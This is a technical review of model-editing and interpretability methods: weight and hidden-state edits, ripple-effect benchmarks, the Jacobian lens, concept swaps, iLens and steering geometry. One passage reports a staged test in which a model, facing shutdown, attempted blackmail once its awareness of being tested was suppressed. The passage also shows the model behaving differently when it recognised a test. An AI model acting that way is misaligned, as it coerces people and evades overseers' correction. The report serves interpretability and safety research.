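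Hidden-state edits are much easier to undo because they don't persist after the run. Restoring a saved copy of the weights undoes a weight edit, but it also removes every later edit. Scialanga and colleagues cite studies in which editing a fact back to its original value did not restore the model and badly damaged its general performance. Weight edits also survived less often when a prompt cast doubt on the new fact. ROME's weight edits survived in 1% to 33% of cases, depending on the model and the wording, while SAKE's hidden-state edits survived in 92% to 99%. Weight edits are best for corrections that should apply everywhere. They can't repair a case like Anita's, where the fact is in the prompt and not in the weights.

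### Was Euler born in Venice?

Hernandez, Li and Andreas used REMEDI to change the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera. GPT-J then wrote that he was a composer born in Venice who had studied in Rome, although the edit specified only the new field. The researchers accept that the text loses some of Euler's identity as a Swiss academic, but add that it reflects a real correlation, since opera is more closely associated with Italy than with Switzerland.

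Whether this is a success depends on the purpose of the edit. Venice is a sensible detail in fiction about an opera composer called Euler, but it is an error if the goal is to correct a database, because learning that Euler worked in opera is no reason to stop believing that he was born in Basel.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tried to define the consequences that an edit should have. They call them ripple effects, meaning all the other facts that must change for the model's knowledge to reflect the world after the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks facts within two steps of the edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

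| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Composition through the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Alias | Prince Roger Nelson also has this brother |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
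| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same |

By the last of these tests, Euler's move to Venice would count as an off-target effect.

For many edits, it is unclear what else the model should then believe. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that model editing faces an old philosophical problem, how a rational person should revise beliefs. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit doesn't settle which. An edit that turns the moon into cheese would change the history of the solar system in ways nobody can list. What follows from an edit also depends on the model's other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had taken this into account. To test editing where the right answers could be calculated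 exactly, they trained a small model on artificial text and worked out how an ideal reasoner's probabilities should change after each edit. The edited model's probabilities regularly differed from the ideal ones.

### Metal olives and two-step facts

Hernandez, Li and Andreas also tested whether redefining a common noun with REMEDI changes the model's related associations in plausible ways. They used a psychological dataset in which people listed the typical features of 541 concepts. They used REMEDI to give a concept a new feature, such as "made of metal" for an olive. They then measured how the model's probabilities changed for features that tend to accompany the new one (shiny), for the concept's original features (green), and for unrelated features.

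| Average change in probability (percentage points) | Accompanying features | Original features | Unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the new feature in the prompt | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| REMEDI | 7.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The average for original features hides both increases and decreases, since an edit can suppress a feature that conflicts with the new one. The correlation between the model's probabilities for accompanying features and people's judgements rose from 0.11 to 0.29, which is still weak.

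The editor's training can explain these numbers without assuming that the model infers shininess from metal. Each training example paired two features that people tend to list together, and the editor learned to raise the probability of one when given a description of the other. The test shows that the editor can do this for pairs it has not seen, and that it doesn't make every feature more likely, but not that the model works out the consequences of an edit by itself.

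Weight editors do poorly at updating the facts that follow from an edit. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and test facts that the model already knew, and average scores still ranged from 38% to 66%. Scores were at least 87% when the test referred to the edited entity by an alias. In GPT-2, ROME scored between 27% and 38% on logical generalisation, both kinds of composition, and relation specificity. Stating the new fact in the prompt, rather than editing the weights, scored best overall.

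*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five weight editors on GPT-J. On average, edits changed 63% of the facts that should have changed and 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The damage was greater where the facts to be preserved had similar keys, as one would expect from ROME's formula, although this evidence is only correlational. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) takes a related approach, using the overlap between the representations of 11,427 facts to predict which of them an edit will disturb.

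Editing hidden states helps somewhat. On the most popular entities in RippleEdits, with Llama 2 7B, SAKE scored 44% on composition through the new object, compared with 28% for ROME. On composition through another subject, SAKE scored 28% and ROME 8%. But Scialanga and colleagues fitted each SAKE edit to about 50 sentences that stated its implications, such as one about the son of a new US president, and much of the gain may come from supplying these implications in advance. A weight editor given such sentences didn't benefit in the same way and still scored lower than ROME on both kinds of composition.

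In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) found that successful edits of several types promote the new answer mainly through attention in the middle and late layers, so their editor, MEGA, changes hidden states there instead. On CounterFact it did slightly better than SAKE. On two kinds of questions about two-step facts in Llama 2 7B, MEGA scored 7% and 25%, and SAKE scored 13% and 24%. SAKE had done much better on the first kind in its own paper. Each test used only 120 edits, and not all of them had questions of both kinds, so small differences mean little.

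A mathematical result may explain part of the difficulty for weight edits. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, asked whether a small change to the weights can be guaranteed to carry its logical consequences. Write $s(q)$ for the model's score for a claim $q$, and $\phi_q$ for the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ then changes the score by approximately

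$$\Delta s(q) \approx \phi_q \cdot \Delta\theta$$

Making a claim more likely should make its negation less likely by the same amount. This holds for every weight change only if $\phi_{\neg q} = -\phi_q$, so the cosine between the two gradients should be −1. Chang and colleagues measured this cosine in recent Qwen and OLMo models and found it strongly positive, at about 0.85 in their main example. An update that makes such a model more confident of a claim will often make it more confident of the negation too.

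Two-step facts are harder still, because they require two claims to hold together. Suppose a rule $F$ produces the gradient for "$p$ and $q$" from the gradients for $p$ and $q$. Chang and colleagues argue that $F$ must be linear in each input if it is to depend only on what small updates can affect. Let $u = \phi_p$. Since "$p$ and $p$" means the same as $p$, $F(u,u) = u$. The same reasoning applied to "not $p$" gives $F(-u,-u) = -u$. But linearity in each input makes the two minus signs cancel:

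$$F(-u,-u) = F(u,u) = u$$

Together these give $u = -u$, so $u$ must be zero, and no small update can change a claim whose gradient is zero. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every small update, though a carefully chosen update could still carry some consequences with it.

The theorem also doesn't cover hidden-state edits, which the model's later, non-linear layers can still use to make inferences. REMEDI has a more basic limitation because it edits the tokens that name an entity, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records contains no "Prince" token.

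### Predicting when the model will ignore its prompt

REMEDI's vectors can also serve as probes. If adding $d = W h_{\text{attr}} + b$ makes the model treat London Bridge as being in Arizona, then a hidden state for "London Bridge" that already points along $d$ may encode that location. Hernandez, Li and Andreas stated a new fact in the prompt, computed one vector for the new fact and another for the old one, and predicted that the model would ignore the prompt if

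$$h_{\text{entity}} \cdot d_{\text{old}} > h_{\text{entity}} \cdot d_{\text{new}}$$

They also used the method to predict when GPT-J would get a fact wrong without help from the prompt. For this, they compared the vector for the truth with one for a false alternative.

| Method | Errors of memory: F1 | Errors of memory: φ | Ignoring the prompt: F1 | Ignoring the prompt: φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed encoding of the description | .34 | .17 | .34 | .08 |
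| Probe trained on true facts | .33 | .21 | .38 | .18 |
| Probe trained on the model's own answers | .53 | .43 | .40 | .21 |
| REMEDI | .39 | .26 | .42 | .24 |
| REMEDI on a model with random weights | .54 | .09 | .51 | .04 |
| Detector trained on labelled errors | .94 | .93 | .94 | .93 |

F1 combines the share of predicted errors that are real with the share of real errors that the method finds. REMEDI has a higher F1 on a network with random weights than on GPT-J, so F1 alone is not a reliable measure of how well the method detects knowledge.

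The explanation is probably how often each model fails. GPT-J ignored the prompt in about 20% of cases. A detector that flags every case would then be right 20% of the time and find every error, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

A random network should favor neither object, so it should fail about half the time, and flagging cases by coin toss would then give an F1 of 0.5. The random model's .51 is therefore about what guessing would produce, while REMEDI's .42 on GPT-J is a little better than guessing. Unlike F1, the φ coefficient stays near 0 for guesses however common the errors are, because it is the correlation between predicted and actual errors. By that measure, REMEDI scores .24 on GPT-J and .04 on the random network.

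REMEDI's vectors were trained only for writing, on prompts that contained no extra facts, yet they predicted when the model would ignore its prompt slightly better than two probes trained for reading. The probe trained on the model's own answers was clearly better at predicting errors of memory.

REMEDI is far from being a practical warning system. The detector trained on labelled errors predicts GPT-J's failures very well, though it doesn't identify which fact the model has missed. REMEDI also needs a user to supply both the correct fact and a plausible wrong one. Its result on ignored prompts did not hold for the other two models, where φ was .01 for GPT-2 XL and .07 for Llama 2 13B.

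## Reading and replacing concepts the model has not said

REMEDI's vectors can test a hidden state only for facts that somebody has thought of in advance. The Jacobian lens avoids this restriction by turning any hidden state into a ranking of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The top of the ranking often includes words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They liken the concepts it finds to the contents of conscious access in humans, but the readouts and edits don't depend on that comparison.

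One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". The prompt describes a spider without naming it. If the model uses the concept "spider" to reach 8, a hidden state in the middle layers should contain that concept, and replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to 6.

### A derivative averaged over a thousand texts

The lens uses the same kind of derivative as the linear approximations for single relations, but averages it over ordinary text instead of prompts about, say, musicians. For each layer $l$, Gurnee and colleagues computed

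$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\; i,\; j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{l}}\right]$$

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian of token $j$'s final hidden state with respect to token $i$'s state at layer $l$. The average covers every pair in which $j$ is the same token as $i$ or a later one, in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read a hidden state, the lens skips the remaining layers, multiplies by $J_l$ instead, and applies the model's own rescaling and unembedding:

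$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\, h)\big)$$

The averaging is essential because a derivative from a single prompt would mix the concept with its role in that prompt. In the web-spinning prompt, for example, strengthening "spider" might mostly raise the probability of "8". Across many unrelated texts, the consistent effect of strengthening "spider" should be to make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point.

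Leaving out the rescaling, the score of a token $t$ is $v_t \cdot h$, where $v_t = J_l^{\top} u_t$ and $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding. Call $v_t$ the token's lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that $v_t$ is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_h\,(u_t \cdot h^{L})\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}}{\partial h}\right]^{\top} u_t = J_l^{\top} u_t = v_t$$

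So the lens's reading direction is also a writing direction by construction, unlike a trained probe's. But this holds only for tiny changes and on average across texts. A swap makes a large change in one particular text, so we need experiments to find out whether it works.

Two older tools also turn hidden states into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's hidden state, as if $J_l$ were the identity matrix. The tuned lens first applies an affine map, which researchers train separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. On a prompt where the model reaches the answer "red" through the intermediate concept Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it gave fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38%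 of the depth onwards, which hid the intermediate step.

The tuned lens skips ahead to the model's output because it is trained to predict it. Of the three tools, it predicts the model's next token best, and the Jacobian lens predicts it worst. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains the difference mathematically in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of replies from outside experts that Anthropic published. A trained map like the tuned lens learns whatever usually follows from a concept, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which describes a change too small to trigger that further computation, so it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

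Nanda also points out that most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from the later tokens in the average. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan" but is likely to come up eventually.

The lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show only the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such concepts or whether an averaged derivative is too crude to find them.

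### From spider to ant

To replace one concept with another, they exchange the amounts of the two lens vectors in the hidden state. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are $v_{\text{spider}}$ and $v_{\text{ant}}$. Then

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the two amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Suppose hidden states had three numbers, with $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_{\text{ant}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2.3, 0.4, 5)$. This $h$ contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", since

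$$2\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.3,\; 0.4,\; 0)$$

After the swap, the vector contains 0.5 of "spider" and 2 of "ant", which gives $(1.7, 1.6, 5)$. The third number stays the same because neither lens vector has a component in that direction. Plain dot products would not separate the two amounts, because the lens vectors are not perpendicular.

Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token of the web-spinning prompt, in the middle layers, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Another swap changed a rhyme before the model had written it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model would have ended the next line with "the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. A Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", and swapping the English words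 "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

They then tested 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, replacing the concept at that step with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap might succeed without changing the model's reasoning. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", replacing it would partly replace the answer too. The overlap could be systematic, since "Paris" might be roughly "France" plus a general direction for capitals. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with direct swaps of the answer at different layers. If swapping the concept worked only through overlap with the answer, both swaps should take effect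 at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

The evidence is weaker in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda and two collaborators built a lens for it from only 25 passages. Their swaps worked on prompts that mix languages and on prompts with misspelled words. On factual questions that need an intermediate step, swapping that step had an effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. They suspect that their questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Their attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, partly because of the difference in depth.

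### One swap, many questions

If the model uses a single representation of "France" for many purposes, the same edit should change its answers to different questions. In the clearest example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, most of these answers would not have changed.

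This example is cleaner than most. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases, including 42 of the 48 for countries and none for number words. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the intended one often ranked lower among its likely answers. Doubling the size of the change raised the number of successes to 101.

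Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present, which Gurnee and colleagues measured by how closely the unedited hidden state pointed along the concept's lens vector. This is unsurprising given the formula. If a hidden state contains 0.1 units of "seven" and none of "nine", exchanging them moves the state by only 0.1 units along each concept's vector, and doubling such a small change has little effect.

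A weak reading could have two causes. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other part of the hidden state, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. In the second case, the failure would be a defect of the lens, but the test can't distinguish between the two cases.

### How much of a concept lies in the lens space?

The lens vectors together span the whole space of hidden states, because the vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. Being in their span therefore doesn't distinguish one concept from another. Gurnee and colleagues count a vector as in the lens space, which they call the J-space, only if it is a sum of positive multiples of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

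To measure how much of a concept the lens vectors capture, the researchers first built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model responded to a request to talk about a concept, such as rugby, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. The closest approximation they found by summing 16 lens vectors accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

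They used both parts in a task where the model silently chooses an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. They swapped the chosen item for another by editing along the lens vectors, the lens part of the concept vectors, or the remainder, and scaled all edits to the same size. They ran a similar test on 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step. In this test, the concept vectors came from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, and the lens part, now a sum of 25 lens vectors, accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance.

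| What they swapped | Replacement among the top five names (%) | Answer fits the replaced step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with lens amounts held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The last row controls for an indirect route. After an edit to the remainder, later layers could derive the new concept from it and write that concept into the lens space, which could then change the output. To block this route, the researchers reset the relevant lens amounts at every token and layer to their values from an unedited run. Editing the remainder then had almost no effect, so most of its effect without this control had passed through the lens space.

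Both comparisons favour the lens part to some extent. Gurnee and colleagues chose lens vectors because they affect what the model writes, so their advantage in the naming task is partly built in. In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a similar point about the finding that many parts of the network respond strongly to lens vectors. A method that selects directions for their influence will find influential ones even if they have little else in common. The success with unstated steps is harder to explain this way, because there the model never writes the concept that the edit replaces.

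The last row also tests the remainder against a conflicting lens space. Resetting the lens amounts keeps the original concept in place, so the lens space might contain "China" while the remainder contains "France". The result shows that the lens space overrides the remainder when the two conflict, but the remainder may still have an effect when they agree.

### Tasks that ignore the swap

The same information can pass through the lens space in one task and bypass it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but which never named it. They then swapped one language for another at the tokens of the question that accompanied the passage. This is what happened with a Spanish passage when they replaced "Spanish" with "French":

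| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (one sentence is in French) | Yes | Yes |

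Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap almost every time, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all six. So even when the lens correctly shows "Spanish", replacing it may not change the language the model writes in.

The edit didn't change the hidden states of the passage itself, so the model could still have gotten the language from them, which probably explains how it kept writing Spanish. But those states were equally available when the model had to name the language, and its answer followed the edit. The two kinds of task must therefore use different information, though the test doesn't show exactly where the information for continuing the text comes from.

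A second test used the number of characters in a line, which a model has to track to break lines in the right place when it continues text with a fixed line width. For one passage, the model correctly gave the width as 46 characters. When the researchers replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, at every token, the answer became 65. Asked for only the first letter of the number, the model answered "F" before the edit and "S" after it. But the edit didn't change where the model broke lines when it continued the passage. Results for 11 passages followed the same pattern.

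In this case the lens contained almost no numbers while the model was continuing the text. They appeared only when a question required them. Exchanging two amounts that are both near zero hardly changes the hidden state, so the unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves. The absence of the numbers is more informative, because the model must have represented the width somewhere to break the lines correctly, but not in a form that the lens could read.

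### Deleting concepts instead of replacing them

Deleting lens vectors shows more broadly which tasks depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. Scores barely changed for multiple-choice questions, judging a text's sentiment and finding an answer in a passage. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model also did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it didn't have to keep the written intermediate results in its hidden states.

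The effect of deleting a concept can depend on the layer, and a deletion at the wrong layer can make the model mention the concept more often. In one experiment, the model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. One task was to name the country described, and the other was to name a different country. Deleting "France" late in the computation made the model less likely to write "France" in both tasks. Deleting it in the first part of the readable layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when the task was to name a different country, the model wrote "France" about five times as often as it did without the deletion.

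One deletion experiment used a staged test of the model's conduct, in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Without any edit, the model said in 71% of its responses that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers deleted the vectors for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words, the model said this in only 3% of its responses and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

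Nanda is cautious about this result because the edit might work only by stopping the model from mentioning a test. Whether a response mentions a test affects how it continues, whatever the hidden states contained beforehand. But he expects some real effect, because before the edit the model didn't blackmail anyone even in the responses that didn't mention a test.

### What a word in the lens does not establish

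A high-ranking word doesn't always describe the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine the code was in Python. The instruction moved "python" sharply up the lens's ranking. They also used a separate linear readout, with the lens part removed, to distinguish real Python from other code. The instruction barely changed this readout, while real Python code shifted it strongly. The same pattern held on average for verb tenses, parts of speech and capital letters. This seriously limits the lens as a way to recover the world state, because it can show a concept that the prompt has merely brought up, even when the model has correctly represented the text as something else.

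The model can also use information that the lens does not show. When the model only had to predict the next word of a passage about past events, it chose verbs in the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

Some concepts can't appear because each lens vector belongs to a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Butlin and his co-authors add that the vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", though the model may have a single concept for all three, and that it has no token for a dog as the one who acts. They treat the lens space as an approximation of the space the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the lens space is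 incomplete and report that they can't make sense of some readouts. They also acknowledge that a flat list of concepts leaves out how the concepts fit together, which Dawlah and colleagues later confirmed for roles in their tests.

Nanda says approximation errors matter more for edits than for readouts. If a lens vector only partly matches the model's own direction for a concept, deleting it leaves some of the concept behind. A stronger edit to remove the rest also strengthens the change along the part of the vector unrelated to the concept, which can damage other information. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it mainly for suggesting explanations that other methods can test.

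His group's follow-up used Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. In Qwen, a token meaning "what does it mean" ranked high after puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering away from this and three related tokens made the model miss jokes more often. Given the remark that a boiled egg is hard to beat, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of recognizing the pun. But steering at any single token had no effect, and deleting the vectors did very little. The group also chose its few test prompts because the tokens were prominent in them, so the finding is preliminary.

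### From single words to phrases

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways to represent concepts that span more than one token. For about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages in which the word would come next, and averaged the model's hidden states just before the word. They then subtracted the overall average and corrected for directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. The resulting vectors, which they call a template lens, work for words of any length. When they replaced the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" one, the model changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" can't produce this change. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate concepts.

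The other extension, the oracle lens, trains one model to describe a hidden state in short phrases. A second model converts each phrase into a vector, and training rewards the first model when a sum of these vectors is close to the original hidden state. In the blackmail scenario, at a point where the Jacobian lens gave only "black", the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him". A phrase like this expresses a relation between people, which a list of separate words can't do. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in hidden states on average, after a correction that puts all directions on an equal scale.

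Natural-language autoencoders similarly use one model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the state from that description. Because the two models train together, Gurnee and colleagues see a risk that the first will add details the hidden state doesn't contain and the second will learn to use them. In the oracle lens, the second model stays fixed while the first trains, which should make invented details less likely, but the reconstruction is much less complete. Other decoders train on examples to answer questions about a hidden state, and they too can describe things that aren't in it.

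Patchscopes, an earlier method, needs no training. It copies a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) object in *iLens* that attention can then bring in information from the new prompt, so the output may describe something the copied state never contained. iLens runs a single hidden state through the model's remaining layers but blocks attention to all other tokens. The feed-forward steps still run, so the readout can use the model's non-linear computation. Because late layers tend to turn everything into a prediction of the next word, iLens also scales down the contributions of layers past 80% of the model's depth.

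Editing with iLens starts from the log-odds $S$ of a concept's token, which are $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for a probability $q$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $S$ with respect to the hidden state. To first order, a change $\Delta h$ raises $S$ by $g \cdot \Delta h$, and the shortest change that reaches a target $S^*$ points along $g$:

$$\Delta h = \frac{S^* - S}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\; g$$

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If $S = -2$ and the target probability is 99%, then $S^* \approx 4.6$. With $g = (3, 4)$, the edit is $\frac{6.6}{25}(3, 4) \approx (0.79, 1.06)$. To replace a concept, Banayeeanzade and colleagues first push the old concept's probability towards 1% and then the new one's towards 99%. They compute a new gradient for each hidden state, whereas the Jacobian lens uses the same vector for "ant" in every text. They then put the edited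 state back into the ordinary model, with attention restored, to see whether the output changes.

In tests on text and images, iLens ranked the right concept among the top ten more often than the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and Patchscopes did for most models, and usually at an earlier layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images, iLens had an average success rate of 54.7%, compared with 25.1% for Patchscopes. Edits made with iLens also moved the models' predictions further towards the new concept.

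iLens improves reading, but like any powerful readout, it may work out a concept that the hidden state does not yet contain. For example, if a hidden state contains only "spider", the remaining layers might compute "eight" from it. An early reading may therefore mean that the model could compute the concept from this state alone, not that it already has. Cutting off attention may also produce hidden states that never occur in normal use, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method rules this out.

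None of these tools can yet dependably monitor a model. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens useful for flagging conversations for human review, but they don't claim that every harmful plan would show up in it. A behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the lens space, as line breaks do. A clear reading also doesn't identify the best place to intervene. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the tuned lens that needs fewer computing resources and can also read the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward steps. The team fitted 482 of these lenses to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The components where a behaviour was clearest were not always the ones where an intervention changed it most.

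## Why information that can be read may not control the output

Even if a probe can tell from a hidden state whether a door is open, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction may not make the model treat an open door as closed, because later layers may read the door's state along a different direction. Training the probe does not ensure that the two directions match.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (1, 1) when the door is open and (−1, −1) when it is closed. The probe reads the first number, and the output layer uses only the second. Changing the first number from 1 to −1 gives (−1, 1). The probe now classifies the door as closed, but the text stays the same.

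A well-trained probe can easily give most of its weight to a number that doesn't affect the text. Both numbers carry the same information, so the best linear classifier gives more weight to the less noisy one. If the first number has a variance of 0.01 around its average and the second has a variance of 1, the first gets 100 times as much weight. An edit along the probe's direction that moves the first number by 2 then moves the second, which does affect the text, by only 0.02. Subtracting the difference between the average hidden states for open and closed doors, which is (2, 2), moves both numbers by 2 and does change the text. This is one reason to steer with differences of averages instead of probe weights.

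Dai and Fan found a direction that predicted counts well, but editing it left the model's answers unchanged. This may be a real case of information that can be read but doesn't control the output. Hernandez, Li and Andreas trained REMEDI on the model's output to avoid this problem. A direction can also control the output on some tasks but not others, as happened when the lens was used to swap a passage's language.

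### One vector to measure a concept, another to steer it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the two kinds of direction are related at the very end of the model. Write $\lambda$ for the final hidden state and $\gamma(y)$ for the row of the unembedding that belongs to the word $y$. The softmax formula then gives

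$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

A concept here is something that can change while everything else about the output stays the same, such as male to female in the pairs "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A concept has a linear representation if the differences for all such pairs point in one direction, $\bar\gamma_W$. This is a reading direction because, by the equation, its dot product with $\lambda$ gives the model's preference for the female word. A trained probe might also pick up correlated properties. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, a probe for gender could partly detect French, whereas $\bar\gamma_W$ would not.

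A steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ has to change this preference without changing others, such as the preference for French over English. Gender and language are "causally separable", since all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). For every concept $Z$ that is separable from $W$, the steering vector must satisfy

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

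The reading direction always satisfies the first condition but may fail the second. Suppose $\bar\gamma_W = (1, 0)$ measures gender and $\bar\gamma_Z = (0.6, 0.8)$ measures French. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the hidden state raises the score for female words by 1, but also raises the score for French words by 0.6. Adding $(0.8, -0.6)$ raises the score for female words by 0.8 and doesn't change the score for French words, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$.

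An inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, connects the two vectors. Park and colleagues look for a matrix $M$ that makes separable concepts perpendicular, and prove that it turns reading directions into steering vectors:

$$\bar\gamma_W^{\top} M\, \bar\gamma_Z = 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W = M\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

The last formula is their estimate of $M$, the inverse of the covariance of all the unembedding vectors. Ordinary angles have no special status here, because multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every final hidden state by the inverse of $A^{\top}$, changes the angles but none of the model's probabilities, and training depends only on the probabilities. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the result, a suitable choice of $A$ puts hidden states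 and words into one shared space, where the ordinary dot product replaces the inner product defined by $M$. Whether reading and writing directions differ therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations are treated as the same.

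The derivation assumes that there are enough separable concepts for their directions to span the whole space. It also assumes that the measurements of separable concepts are uncorrelated for words drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that knowing a word is French gives almost no information about its gender. Even under these assumptions, many matrices qualify, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest without a principle that singles it out. They also leave the middle layers, where most probes and edits operate, to future work.

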